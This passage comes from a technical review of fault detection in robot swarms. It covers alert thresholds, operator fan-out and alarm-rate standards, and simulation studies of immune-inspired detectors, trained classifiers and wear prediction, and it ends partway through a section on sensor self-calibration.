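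The value of p must account for how rare faults are. In the 500-robot example, p for an average alert is 0.13, not 0.9, so interrupting the person is worthwhile only if they could prevent a loss nearly eight times as large as the loss the interruption causes.

Dunn and Sands, who co-chair the committee behind the American alarm standard, define L in much the same way, basing an alarm's priority on how much the outcome depends on whether the operator responds. They found that many plants gave the highest priority to whatever was furthest from its normal value, and that some control systems had this rule built in. Ranking robots by how abnormal they look would repeat this mistake. In some plants, a review based on consequences and the time available changed 80 per cent of the priorities, mostly to lower ones.

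Dunn and Sands also advise designers to assume that automatic protections work, and to count only the next consequence in the chain of events, not the worst possible one. If a six-rotor drone's safety monitor has already switched it to four rotors, the preventable loss is whatever follows from slower flight. A crash would count only if the monitor had failed, and that failure should have its own alert.

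The rule depends on good estimates of L and C, but L changes with the task and C goes up when the supervisor is busy. If a designer sets L too low for some kind of fault, the supervisor never gets the alert and may never discover that L was wrong. A list of suppressed alerts that the supervisor can open when there is time would be an easy safeguard.

### How many robots one person can look after

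Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Wood calculated it in *Fan-out* (2004) by dividing a robot's activity time (how long it works usefully after a command) by its interaction time (how long the person spends on the robot). If a robot works for ten minutes after each one-minute interaction, one person can operate ten robots.

A common version of the model uses neglect time instead, the time a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time,

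Fan-out = NT/IT + 1

The two versions agree if the robot keeps working during the interaction, because activity time is then NT + IT. If the robot stands idle, Olsen and Wood's figure is lower by one. They preferred activity time because it was easier to measure. They had first estimated neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until the robots stopped making progress, but the estimates were too high. Real users stepped in sooner because they saw a dead end ahead or did not trust the robot.

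One study measured fan-out by giving each person 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and counting how many were active on average. Groups of eight people raced to find ten targets in a maze. The average was 1.5 for robots that stopped at every obstacle and 5.1 for robots that planned a route around nearby ones. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the planning robots averaged 9.1. The number of robots a person can manage therefore depends on how the robots navigate and how many obstacles they face. The simulated robots never crashed or failed, so the results don't directly show how many robots a person can supervise when some are faulty.

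Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, objected that the model leaves out waiting. A vehicle in trouble may have to wait because the person is busy with another one or because the person has not noticed the problem. With WT for the sum of these waits, the corrected formula is

Fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With nine minutes of neglect time and one of interaction time, the fan-out is ten. Two minutes of waiting bring it down to four.

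Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. People lost an average of 264 seconds by not noticing problems, compared with 35 seconds to queuing. In the busier of two half-hour sessions, allowing for waiting reduced the estimated number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36 per cent with the most automated of four displays, and by up to 67 per cent with the others. Only three people used each display, so the percentages are rough, and the researchers meant the estimate as an upper limit rather than a prediction. Even so, the large gap between the two delays is a good argument for having alerts.

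In the same experiment, one display highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and suggested schedule changes. People became so absorbed in fixing these future problems that they overlooked aircraft that needed attention immediately.

*Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) describes how Breslow and colleagues adapted the fan-out model to predict how likely a supervisor was to fail to prevent damage to a vehicle, and used the prediction to decide when to send an alert. Timing matters because an alert that comes too late is useless, even if the fault is serious. This approach is close to the expected-harm rule, but it also accounts for the supervisor's limits.

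Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) concluded in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* that software should advise people on which robot to attend to rather than choose for them, because small changes in the situation can make its underlying model wrong. They had earlier asked 16 people to use two, four, six or eight robots to collect objects from a simulated building. Scores were highest with four to six robots. With eight, people could have left some idle, but only three did. The others tended to send in too many and could not get them all out in time.

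These experiments concern robots that work independently and need individual instructions. A swarm supervisor can direct 100 drones with one command, so fan-out limits how many robots can need individual attention, not the size of the swarm. Waiting may also do more harm in a swarm if the robot in trouble is holding the others in place.

Suppose the 500 robots need the supervisor only for alerts, and each alert takes five minutes. If all alerts were true, each robot would need attention once every 111 hours, and one person could look after about 1,300 robots. With false alerts included, each robot needs attention every 14.5 hours, and one person can look after about 175, before any correction for waiting.

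Alerts wait much longer as the supervisor gets busier. In the simplest queueing model, alerts arrive at random and take a random time to handle, here five minutes on average. The average wait is five minutes at six alerts an hour, 15 minutes at nine and 55 minutes at eleven. At 34.5 an hour, the supervisor gets nearly three hours of work every hour and never catches up. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people did markedly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. At five minutes each, that is about eight alerts an hour.

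### Alarm limits in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries arrived at similar numbers through their own alarm guidance. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association published the guide EEMUA 191 in 1999. The International Society of Automation followed with the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009, which the International Electrotechnical Commission adapted into IEC 62682. The current versions include IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). An alarm in these documents corresponds to an alert in a swarm, because it signals an abnormal condition that requires a response. Dunn and Sands use "alert" for something the operator only needs to be aware of, which they say belongs on a separate list.

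The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles alarm rate limits from the 2016 edition of the ISA standard, its IEC counterpart and the 2013 edition of the EEMUA guide. The target in normal operation is an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes. About two is below standard, and more than two is poor. Dunn and Sands give the same scale per hour: fewer than six alarms is very likely to be acceptable, 12 is about the most an operator can manage, and more than 30 is very likely to be too demanding.

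An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. The usual threshold is more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and the flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target is to spend less than one per cent of the time in flood. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that Esso's investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift at a plant, about 12 a minute.

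The supervisor of the 500 robots receives 34.5 alerts an hour, which is above the rate that Dunn and Sands consider too demanding. This averages fewer than six alerts in ten minutes, so most of the time it would not count as a flood. If the alerts arrive at random, about three per cent of ten-minute periods would contain more than ten. A designer who checked only for floods could therefore miss most of the overload.

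The target of one alarm every ten minutes gives an operator time to assess the problem, act and see the reading recover, according to the IChemE Safety Centre. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering accepts that an operator might deal with ten alarms in ten minutes, but only briefly and only if they are simple. It also says that more human-factors research is needed to validate the published targets, so they are best read as the industry's working judgement. They roughly match the queueing calculation, which is mildly reassuring, but the match depends on the assumed five minutes per alert.

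### What does not carry over to swarms

The Safety Centre warns that its benchmarks are for process industries with central control rooms, and that other industries have to adjust them. The adjustment could be large for swarms, because a supervisor in the field may have other work to do and events can move much faster than in a refinery. The Melbourne show went wrong within a minute of the first take-off, so an alert rate averaged over ten minutes would have been little use.

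In a well-run plant, a team reviews each alarm and writes down its probable cause, the correct response and the consequence of doing nothing. A swarm's outlier detector may give only a robot's number and a score, so the supervisor has to work out the rest. A high-pressure alarm usually means that the pressure is high, even if nobody needs to act on it, whereas an outlier alert is only an inference that something is wrong.

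A swarm also has spares, so the hiker search can lose ten drones and still succeed, whereas a plant may have only one pump for a job. Under the plant definition, the loss of a drone that others can replace would not be an alarm, because it requires no immediate response. Dunn and Sands describe a basic configuration that raised an alarm whenever a pump was not running, even if the operators had switched it off on purpose. A swarm's alarm system could easily have the same fault if it reported every drone that lands to recharge.

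The limit on alerts per person still applies to swarms, and it does not grow with the number of robots. If the supervisor of 500 robots can take 12 alerts an hour, the 4.5 true ones leave room for 7.5 false ones. The detector can then be wrong in at most one test in 4,000, a quarter of the error rate in the example. At the more comfortable limit of six alerts an hour, it can be wrong in at most one test in 20,000. With about 1,330 robots, the true alerts alone reach 12 an hour. Beyond that size, even a detector with no false positives would overload one person, so the designer has to let the swarm handle more faults itself or add a second supervisor.

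## Simulation studies of finding the robot that behaves unlike the others

A supervisor of 500 robots can handle 12 alerts an hour. If real faults take up 4.5 of those, a detector that tests each robot once a minute can raise a false alarm in only one test in 4,000. Researchers have mostly measured detectors in simulation, where they can choose which robot to break and so know which one is faulty.

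The crossregulation model treats whatever most robots are doing as normal, so nobody has to redefine correct behaviour when the task changes. It began as an account of how the immune system tolerates the body's own tissues, even as these change during puberty, while still attacking infections. Programmers had already used it to filter spam before *Abnormality Detection in Multiagent Systems Inspired by the Adaptive Immune System* (Tarapore, Christensen and colleagues, 2013) applied it to simulated robots. The 2017 study by Tarapore and colleagues added realistic sensors and a way for the robots to vote.

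### Six questions about each neighbour

The 2017 simulations used 20 e-pucks in a walled arena three metres square. Each robot can sense the distance and direction of others up to a metre away. If two neighbours are at distances d₁ and d₂, and the angle between them is φ, the observer can work out how far apart they are:

distance = √(d₁² + d₂² − 2d₁d₂ cos φ)

Two neighbours at 30 and 40 centimetres, seen at right angles, are therefore 50 centimetres apart. The observer also corrects for its own movement to estimate how far each neighbour has travelled. It then answers six questions about each one, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no:

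1. Has it had another robot within 15 centimetres for most of the last ten seconds?
2. Has it had one between 15 and 30 centimetres away for most of that time?
3. Has it moved more than 7.5 centimetres in those ten seconds, which is 15 per cent of the farthest it could have gone?
4. Does it turn while moving in more than five per cent of observations?
5. Does it turn that often when other robots are nearby?
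6. Does it turn that often when no robot is nearby?

The answers form a feature vector such as 111110. Robots share their answers and keep the majority answer to each question, which removes some of the sensor noise.

The observed robot reports how sharply it is turning, and the observer measures how far it has moved. A turn counts only if the robot is moving, because a robot whose wheels are slipping would otherwise appear to be manoeuvring normally.

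### Why common vectors win

Each robot runs its own copy of the immune model. For every neighbour, it creates a simulated "presenting cell" that displays the neighbour's vector. Two kinds of T-cell compete for space on these cells. In the body, effector cells would launch an attack and regulatory cells would restrain them. The robot tolerates a vector if regulatory cells come to outnumber effector cells for it, and classes the vector as abnormal if effector cells win.

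Each presenting cell has three binding sites. An effector multiplies only if no regulatory cell is bound to the same presenting cell, and a regulatory cell multiplies only if at least one effector is.

If all the sites are full and the two kinds are equally common, an effector has a 25 per cent chance that neither of the other two sites holds a regulatory cell, while a regulatory cell has a 75 per cent chance that at least one of them holds an effector. Regulatory cells divide at only 0.7 times the effectors' rate, but their numbers grow about twice as fast. If only a fifth of the sites are full, the chances become 81 per cent for effectors and 19 per cent for regulatory cells, and effector numbers grow about six times as fast.

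A vector that many neighbours show creates many presenting cells, which support enough T-cells to fill the sites, so the regulatory cells can dominate, whereas a vector that only one neighbour shows supports few T-cells, and the effector cells dominate. The model therefore classifies a vector by how many neighbours show it and does not need a list of normal vectors.

A T-cell that grew in response to one vector can also bind to similar ones. Tarapore, Lima and colleagues, in *To err is robotic, to tolerate immunological* (2015), set the strength of this binding at

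θ = exp(−H / (c × l))

where H is the number of answers that differ, l is the length of the vector and c is a constant, 0.15. With six answers, the strength is 1 for identical vectors, 0.33 for one difference, 0.11 for two and 0.04 for three. This lets a robot that is only slightly unusual benefit from the tolerance its neighbours have earned.

### A small example by hand

In the 2015 version, each robot watched its ten nearest neighbours, and the settings made it tolerate any vector that at least two of them showed. It also tolerated a vector that only one neighbour showed if that vector differed in only one answer from a vector that two or more showed. The 2015 study used slightly different questions, but the rule works equally well with the six above.

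Suppose one robot in a flock has these ten neighbours:

| Neighbours | Vector | Behaviour | Differences from nearest common vector | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 111110 | Moving in the middle of the flock | 0 | Tolerated |
| 2 | 011110 | Moving where the flock is looser | 0 | Tolerated |
| 1 | 101110 | Moving with only close companions | 1 | Tolerated |
| 1 | 010000 | Standing still with dead motors | 3 | Abnormal |

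The robot with only close companions has a unique vector, but regulatory cells from the six robots in the middle bind to it at a third of full strength. The robot with dead motors most closely matches the pair in the looser part of the flock, but their regulatory cells bind to it at only a twenty-fifth of full strength.

In the 2017 version, robots combine their individual verdicts on a neighbour by majority vote. They collect verdicts for nine seconds and vote during the tenth. Once a robot has more than five votes about a neighbour, it records the majority view and passes it on. The robots clear their lists after each round, so a robot that recovers can be judged normal again.

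### How well it worked

Tarapore and colleagues tested seven permanent faults in five tasks. They ran each combination of fault and task 20 times, for ten minutes each, with one faulty robot among the 20 in the swarm. Four tasks were simple: gathering, spreading out, flocking and travelling to a beacon. The fifth was foraging, in which robots search for a resource, signal its position and carry it to a nest.

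In the simple tasks, the swarm detected the faulty robot 89 per cent of the time on average if one or both motors had died, or if its proximity sensors gave maximum or random readings. It did much worse with proximity sensors that never registered anything (55 per cent) and with a scrambled range-and-bearing sensor (32 per cent). The standard deviations for these two faults were 36 and 41 percentage points, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular run. A scrambled sensor made no difference while robots were spreading out, because that task didn't use it. In a flock, the faulty robot could still roughly follow the others, which was enough for it to blend in.

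In foraging, the swarm detected the other six faults 84 per cent of the time. It wrongly classed healthy robots as faulty one to three per cent of the time, depending on the task. That is far above the rate of one in 4,000 that leaves room for alerts about real faults, although merging would combine repeated alerts about the same robot.

The 2015 study counted each unbroken series of false positives as one false alarm, which makes a supervisor's load easier to estimate. With no filter, the median was 15 false alarms per 25-minute run with 20 robots. When the robots raised an alarm only after a neighbour had looked abnormal for ten seconds without a break, the median fell to 0.5. If the rate per robot stayed the same, 500 robots would produce about 30 false alarms an hour. That matches the load in the earlier example with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and it is still too much for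 one person.

The filter also made detection slower. In one test, a robot that had been gathering with the others began to spread out by itself. The median time to detect it rose from 11.6 to 26.7 seconds, and in three of the 20 runs no robot detected it. Detection took longer in the 2017 version, averaging 51 seconds when the robots' clocks agreed. When Tarapore and colleagues set the clocks several seconds apart, the delay rose to 127 seconds and the share of runs with a successful detection fell from 90 to 80 per cent.

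Swarm size mattered less in the 2015 simulations. Swarms of 20 to 100 robots performed about equally well, except that a robot driving in circles was harder to spot in the larger crowds that formed around it. Using up to 15 features instead of six changed accuracy by no more than eight per cent.

### Training on known faults

A designer who can produce examples of broken robots can train a detector on them instead of relying on faulty behaviour being rare. Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots*, trained two kinds of classifier on simulated runs in which the faulty robots were known. One was logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability. The other combined up to 14 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

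Five measurements replaced the yes-or-no questions: the speeds of the two wheels, the distance to the nearest neighbour, the average distance to all neighbours, and the distance travelled in the last ten seconds. The classifier takes ten sets of these measurements from the last second and labels a robot faulty if the probability of a fault exceeds 0.5, after which the robots vote.

To compare this with the crossregulation model, Carminati and colleagues used the same arena, the same seven faults and the four simple tasks. They scored the detectors by

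F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall, the share of faults that the detector finds. This score favours recall. A detector that finds 90 per cent of faults but is right in only half its alerts scores 0.78, whereas one that finds half the faults and is right in 90 per cent of its alerts scores 0.55. That may suit a swarm that responds to faults automatically and cheaply, but a supervisor with too many alerts might prefer the detector with the lower score.

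The classifiers with numerical measurements did better than the crossregulation model in 20 of the 28 combinations of task and fault. Classifiers that used the original six questions did better than the model in 17, so most of the improvement came from the labelled training rather than the finer measurements. The measurements did help when a robot could no longer sense others nearby while the swarm was gathering. The faulty robot came closer to its neighbours than a healthy one would, which can be seen from the measured distance but not from whether a neighbour is within 15 centimetres.

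No classifier could find a fault that had no effect on behaviour, and the scrambled sensor went undetected while the robots were spreading out. The training and test faults were of the same seven kinds, so the results don't show how a classifier would handle a fault that nobody had thought to simulate. A method based on rarity ought to have an advantage with such faults.

Carminati and colleagues suggest that each robot could also apply the classifier to itself, but they tested only detection by neighbours. They warn that self-detection could be wrong if the fault affected the sensors supplying the data. For example, a robot with broken speed sensors and motors might register movement while standing still.

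### Choosing the measurements automatically

In *A Data-Driven Method for Metric Extraction to Detect Faults in Robot Swarms*, Lee, Milner and Hauert (2022) aimed to enable robots to detect their own faults. Their method chooses the measurements that best separate faulty robots from healthy ones, using only data that a robot can collect on board. The robots' task was to find boxes in a warehouse and carry them to a delivery area.

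The method compares each measurement in robots with a known fault and in normal robots. It uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other, together with a measure of how large the difference is. The result is a "discriminatory power" between 0 and 1. Lee and Hauert, in *Towards Fault Mitigation in a Robot Swarm Using Neuroevolution*, published the scores for six faults, including these:

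| Fault | Speed | Boxes delivered | Searching or carrying | Objects in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot move | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Moves at 10% of full speed | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Moves at 50% of full speed | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Cannot lift boxes | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Cannot put boxes down | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Surrounding cameras failed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

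Each row has a different pattern, which Lee and Hauert call a signature. A robot that has delivered nothing could have any of several faults. If it also moves normally and always carries a box, it probably cannot put the box down. The supervisor could then see a likely cause as well as the robot's number.

These scores measure how far two groups differ, not how often a working detector would be right, so a score of 0.72 for deliveries does not mean that counting deliveries finds 72 per cent of the robots that cannot lift. Delivery counts also take longer to become useful than speed readings, because a robot has to work for some time before a low count means anything.

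The hardest fault to detect was running at half speed, for which no measurement scored above 0.19. The swarm could tolerate this fault, and deliveries got worse when Lee and Hauert simulated removing the half-speed robots or having them respond in other ways. A supervisor would have little need to know about such a robot during the mission, although a repair team might want to know afterwards.

### A robot that disagrees with the swarm

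In *SyncSBC*, Raveendra, Mattson and Brown (2026) trained a neural network to recognise what the whole swarm is doing from one robot's sensor, then looked for robots for which the network's output differed from the rest.

Each robot has a single forward-facing distance sensor. The pattern of its readings over time depends on whether the robots are gathering, circling one another or spreading out. The researchers trained the network on eight simulated robots, and it correctly identified the swarm's behaviour in more than 95 per cent of held-out simulated data. Each robot smooths its estimates, decides which behaviour the swarm is showing and exchanges that conclusion with robots in radio range.

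This exchange is meant to let all the robots change task together, but it also reveals anomalies. In one version, a robot raises its estimate of how likely it is to be anomalous when it firmly rejects a behaviour that the others are confirming. In another, it raises the estimate when it repeatedly disagrees with the largest group of robots that share a conclusion.

Raveendra and colleagues trained the network in simulation but tested the anomaly detection on eight real robots. In one scenario, they halted a single robot while the others spread out, and its anomaly estimate rose over time. In the other, they gave two robots different movement rules from the rest, and the estimates for both stayed high. These tests show that disagreement can reveal an odd robot, but the changes were large and deliberate, and the paper does not report how often healthy robots wrongly flagged themselves.

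Training needs examples of each swarm behaviour but not of faults, which helps because behaviours are easier to list than faults. As with other forms of self-detection, a robot that has lost power or that an attacker controls may never report itself.

### When the whole swarm changes task

The assumption that rare behaviour means a fault is most reliable when the whole swarm changes what it is doing. In the 2017 study, all the robots switched from one task to another and back, either together or one by one at intervals of up to 25 seconds. False positives averaged no more than one per cent.

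The slow switch is the more demanding test, because the first robot to change is the only one behaving the new way for 25 seconds. The detector's delay probably keeps that robot from being classed as abnormal, since the swarm normally takes about 51 seconds to decide, and by then two more robots have changed. If the interval between changes were several minutes, the early robots would look much more like the lone robot that began to spread out in the 2015 test, which its neighbours classed as abnormal 70 per cent of the time.

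A change in the surroundings caused slightly more false positives. When Tarapore and colleagues removed the resource from the foraging arena, the rate rose to three per cent for the 140 seconds it took robots to finish their last deliveries and return to searching. Software could reasonably hold back weak alerts for a few minutes after a known change of task, but nobody had ordered this change, so the software might not have known about it.

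The trained classifiers are less flexible. Carminati and colleagues built a separate one for each task, so the robots would have to select the right one. SyncSBC is designed to handle changes of task, and its robots switched from circling to gathering to spreading out, but it would have no correct label for a legitimate fourth behaviour.

### Healthy robots with unusual jobs

Foraging also gives some robots unusual jobs. On average across the runs, robots spent 64 per cent of their time exploring, 28 per cent returning to the nest, six per cent signalling and two per cent collecting. Even so, the swarm classed healthy robots correctly 98 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that a signalling robot's vector may not be unique, since robots that are loading or unloading also stand still.

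The swarm could have misclassified signalling robots a third of the time and still reached the 98 per cent figure, because signalling took up only six per cent of the robots' time. The study does not break the errors down by job. The robots also took turns at these jobs, whereas the two relay drones over the ridge in the hiker search do the same unusual job all day.

Comparing relays only with other relays would help, but if there are just two and one drifts away, there is no majority to show which is wrong. For a rare job, the designer may still have to describe correct behaviour, for example by giving the relay a position to hold.

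### When most robots share a fault

Outlier detection fails most clearly when a fault is common, and with the 2015 settings two robots with the same fault can be enough. In the flock example, if a second robot with dead motors replaces one of the six in the middle, two neighbours show the vector 010000, so the observer tolerates both.

How often this would happen depends on how the faulty robots are spread out. If they mix randomly with the others and all show the same vector, an observer that sees one has a 37 per cent chance of seeing at least one more among its nine other neighbours when five per cent of the swarm is faulty. The chance rises to 61 per cent when ten per cent is faulty and 87 per cent when 20 per cent is. Votes from observers that see only one of the faulty robots could correct some of these errors. Tarapore and colleagues tested one faulty robot at a time, so their detection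 rates do not apply to swarms with several faulty robots.

In the 2015 study, all 20 robots stopped moving for over eight minutes, and the detector treated them as normal. This was the intended result, because stopping was the swarm's new task, not a fault. In another experiment in the same study, a single robot that stopped represented a dead battery. A detector that learns only from the robots' behaviour cannot tell an order to stop from a failure that stops every robot. SyncSBC would probably have a similar problem, since a healthy robot in a mostly faulty swarm would disagree with the largest group.

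Classifiers trained on labelled faults avoid this because they do not compare each robot with the majority. Carminati and colleagues varied each robot's chance of being faulty from 10 to 90 per cent, and the average F₂ score hardly changed, except that it was better in one task at 10 per cent. This is a real advantage, but the score overstates it. If nine robots in ten are faulty, a useless detector that calls every robot faulty has a precision of 90 per cent and scores 0.98. If one in ten is faulty, the same detector scores only 0.36. The score can therefore stay steady while a detector gets worse at recognising healthy robots.

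A supervisor relying on outlier detection would also need to check the swarm as a whole, such as whether the searched area is growing at the planned rate. This would reveal that 70 drones with the same compass error were not searching properly, although it would not identify which drones were faulty.

### What the simulations leave out

The simulated sensors and motors have noise, but many other conditions are simpler than they would be outdoors. The faults in these studies are mostly permanent and present from the start, and healthy robots all work equally well. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) notes that the problem is then reduced to detecting a sudden failure as soon as possible. In a real fleet with old and new motors, healthy robots would vary more, so a faulty one would stand out less.

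Communication is also unusually dependable. Carminati and colleagues let the scrambled range-and-bearing sensor disrupt a robot's movement but not the messages it sent for fault detection, even though the robot uses the same device for both. They argue that other robots could easily recognise one that sends garbled messages or none. That may be true in an arena three metres wide, where neighbours are rarely far away, but a drone in a wooded valley may go silent only because a hill is blocking its signal.

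Tarapore and colleagues used simulation largely because e-pucks are expensive. *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* (Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen, 2019) later applied the method to real e-pucks. None of the simulations included a human supervisor, so designers still have to decide how to present the detection results to one.

### A yes or no, a score or a reason

| Method | What it needs beforehand | What it could send a supervisor |
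|---|---|---|
| Crossregulation model, Tarapore and colleagues | Features and thresholds, but no examples of faults | A yes or no from the swarm's vote |
| Trained classifiers, Carminati and colleagues | Labelled examples of faulty and healthy robots in each task | A probability, or a yes or no |
| Chosen measurements, Lee and Hauert | Runs with known faults | A pattern that suggests a cause |
| SyncSBC, Raveendra and colleagues | Examples of each swarm behaviour | A score that each robot gives itself |

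A yes-or-no verdict is easy to display, but if ten robots receive a "yes" at once, it gives the supervisor no basis for choosing between them. The number of votes for each verdict could serve as a rough score for ranking the robots.

A classifier's probability needs correcting before it is used in the rule that weighs expected harm against the burden of an interruption. Carminati and colleagues removed some of the healthy examples from the training data so that faults would not be too rare. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of faulty and healthy robots gives a robot a 90 per cent probability of being faulty. If only one per cent of robots in the real swarm are faulty, the correct probability is about eight per cent. SyncSBC's score also needs checking against real outcomes before anyone treats 0.9 as a 90 per cent probability.

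The cause of a robot's unusual behaviour is the output these studies provide least often. O'Keeffe and colleagues observed in 2018 that work on active fault tolerance in swarms had so far left out diagnosis. The signatures from the warehouse come closest to a diagnosis, but each comes from runs with a single kind of fault, and a robot with two faults might match neither signature.

Software could translate the vector behind the crossregulation model's verdict into words. For 010000, the alert could read "Drone 41 has stopped moving, and other drones are nearby." The same alert would fit a drone with dead motors, a drone caught in a tree or a healthy drone boxed in by a broken one, so the supervisor would need further evidence to tell whether Drone 41 itself is faulty. The supervisor would still learn more from the alert than from an anomaly score, and would know where to point a camera.

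## Simulation studies of wear, intermittent faults and faults that spread

An alert such as "Drone 41 has stopped moving" suits a fault that begins at a clear moment. A motor that slowly fills with dust has no such moment, so a single alert may come long before the drone needs help, or too late for it to fly home. A position sensor that repeatedly cuts out for a few seconds could set off a new alert each time. A faulty drone that disturbs six healthy neighbours could set off seven alerts, six of them about drones that need no repair.

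### Going home before a part fails

O'Keeffe and Millard (2023) proposed in *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* that robots should return for maintenance before they fail. They simulated five robots digging a tunnel, where a broken-down robot can block the others. The robots carried soil back to the entrance, where the researchers assumed a person would service any robot that needed it.

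In this simulation, wear shows up first in power use. A clogged motor draws more power to keep up its speed, and it slows down only when it cannot draw any more. Each robot stores 50 power readings, or five seconds' worth, for digging and for each of four kinds of driving. It goes in for maintenance if the median for an activity exceeds a fixed limit. The robot records each activity separately because a healthy robot draws more power when loaded than when empty.

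Over ten runs of 15 minutes, nine robots ran out of power when nobody dealt with the wear, and none did when robots went back early. With early returns, the swarm also dug much more, but it used almost twice as much power as a swarm without wear. The weak point was the digging tools, which could wear a good deal between readings because robots spent little of their time digging. O'Keeffe and Millard suggest regularly testing parts that robots seldom use.

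In later simulations, O'Keeffe rated each motor and sensor from 1 (perfect) to 0 (useless). Ten robots fetched items from three sites and carried them to a base. They collected the most when each robot went for maintenance once any part's rating fell to a threshold between 0.7 and 0.8. At higher thresholds they lost time on needless trips, and at 0.3 or below some could not get back.

*Anticipating Degradation* compares this with shutting a faulty robot down on the spot and sending out a new one from the base. Shutting a robot down avoids the trip back, but the dead robot becomes an obstacle. A working robot spends extra time steering round a dead one, which makes it more likely to fail in the same place and enlarge the obstacle. In an arena with three narrow corridors, dead robots sometimes blocked the corridors completely. With a perfect fault detector, returning early did about as well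 as shutting down, or better, in almost every setting.

### Detecting slow decline

Real swarms have no perfect detector, so O'Keeffe developed the Artificial Antibody Population Dynamics model, first released in December 2024. Like the crossregulation model, it is inspired by the immune system and tolerates behaviour that many robots share. It can also store examples of past faults.

Six times a second, each robot records its speed, turning rate and power draw. The model cuts the record into five-second samples and keeps any that differ from those it already has. Each sample is an "antibody" with a score that starts at zero. Every 50 seconds, the model updates the score using

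change in score = M(1 + 0.24F) − 0.3S − 1.2

where M is how closely the sample matches the robot's own last 50 seconds, F is its closest match in a library of known faults, and S is the sum of its matches with the other robots' last 50 seconds. The numbers are the settings for motor faults. The model deletes a sample whose score falls below zero and reports a fault if a score exceeds 1.

Suppose one of ten robots has a slow motor. A sample of its behaviour matches the robot's own recent record at 3 and those of the other nine robots at 0.5 each, so S is 4.5. With an empty library, the score rises by 3 − 1.35 − 1.2 = 0.45 at each update and passes 1 at the third update, after 150 seconds. If the library holds a similar fault with a match of 1, the score rises by 1.17 and the model reports the fault at the first update. If all the robots are equally slow and each matches the sample at 3, the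 score falls by 6.3 and the model deletes the sample.

The model fills the library with samples it has reported as faulty. A designer therefore does not have to label examples, but false alarms can also get into the library.

In tests with one robot wearing out among nine healthy ones, the model typically flagged a worn motor once its condition had fallen to between 0.40 and 0.53 with an empty library, or between 0.54 and 0.60 with a full one. This was later than the target of 0.75 but early enough for the robot to get home. In the typical run, the model never wrongly classed a robot as faulty.

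For a supervisor, false alarms should be measured by their number rather than their duration. One version of the model, which used a larger library for sensor faults, raised at least as many false alarms as true ones in some tests. The false alarms were brief and took up little of the running time, but each could have interrupted somebody. The line between right and wrong alarms is also arbitrary when parts wear gradually. O'Keeffe notes that if the ideal point for an alarm is 0.75, a "false" alarm at 0.76 is more useful than a correct one at 0.6.

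The model also diagnoses faults. It handles motors and sensors separately, so a correct detection always shows which of the two is worn. It looks up the repair that fixed the closest match in the library to tell whether the left motor, the right motor or both have worn. This was right in 87 per cent of cases, excluding false alarms, but three-quarters of all detections involved both motors, so a program that always answered "both" would have done nearly as well.

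Wear across the whole swarm is harder to handle. False alarms stayed rare when up to five of the ten robots were wearing out, but became more common with six or more, at which point healthy robots could become the outliers.

In the final tests, every robot in swarms of ten and 20 wore out at an accelerated rate. The swarms still collected between 70 and 97 per cent of what they collected with a perfect detector. Typically, no robots ran out of power away from the base when they could navigate on their own, but a few did when they had to stay within range of one another to navigate. Many robots in that second group also finished with badly worn motors. The wear was hard to detect because they spent much of the time waiting, and a motor shows signs of wear only when it is turning.

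*Anticipating Degradation* also used the same detector to compare the two responses more realistically. Swarms whose robots returned early collected between 64 and 950 per cent more than swarms that shut faulty robots down, except in one setting. This comparison favours early return, because the detector's settings suited it. In a harder test, the shutdown method had a perfect detector at its best threshold, and early return then did between 16 per cent worse and 50 per cent better. The exception in both comparisons was a swarm of five that had to stay in contact to navigate. Five robots were too few for that task, and a robot that left for maintenance gave up its place in the chain.

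### A maintenance forecast

The supervisor could see worn robots in a list, ordered by when each must start for home, rather than as alerts. Predicting that time requires the rate of wear as well as the robot's present condition. In the foraging simulations, each part's condition had a 1 to 15 per cent chance of dropping by 0.01 every second. At the fastest rate, a part falls from 0.75 to 0.3 in five minutes on average, and at the slowest it takes 75 minutes. The prediction must also include distance, because a drone at the far end of the valley has to turn back sooner than one near the base.

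The antibody model detects that a part has worn but doesn't predict how long it will last, and O'Keeffe leaves estimates of severity to future work. With a forecast, the software could send most drones home without interrupting anyone. It would need the supervisor if a drone could no longer get back, or if too many had to return at once. The hiker search needs 90 of its 100 drones, so 11 returning in the same hour would justify an alert, even though a single return would not.

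### Correcting a sensor instead of reporting it

A robot with a worn sensor can sometimes stay at work if it knows how unreliable the sensor is. Chin and Pinciroli (2024), in *Adaptive Self-Calibration for Minimalistic Collective Perception by Imperfect Robot Swarms*, had simulated robots work this out from their neighbours. The robots crossed a floor of black and white tiles to estimate f, the fraction of tiles that were black. Each robot's sensor reported the right colour with probability b, so the share of tiles that looked black was

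q = bf + (1 − b)(1 − f)

A robot that knows b can therefore calculate

f = (q + b − 1)/(2b − 1)

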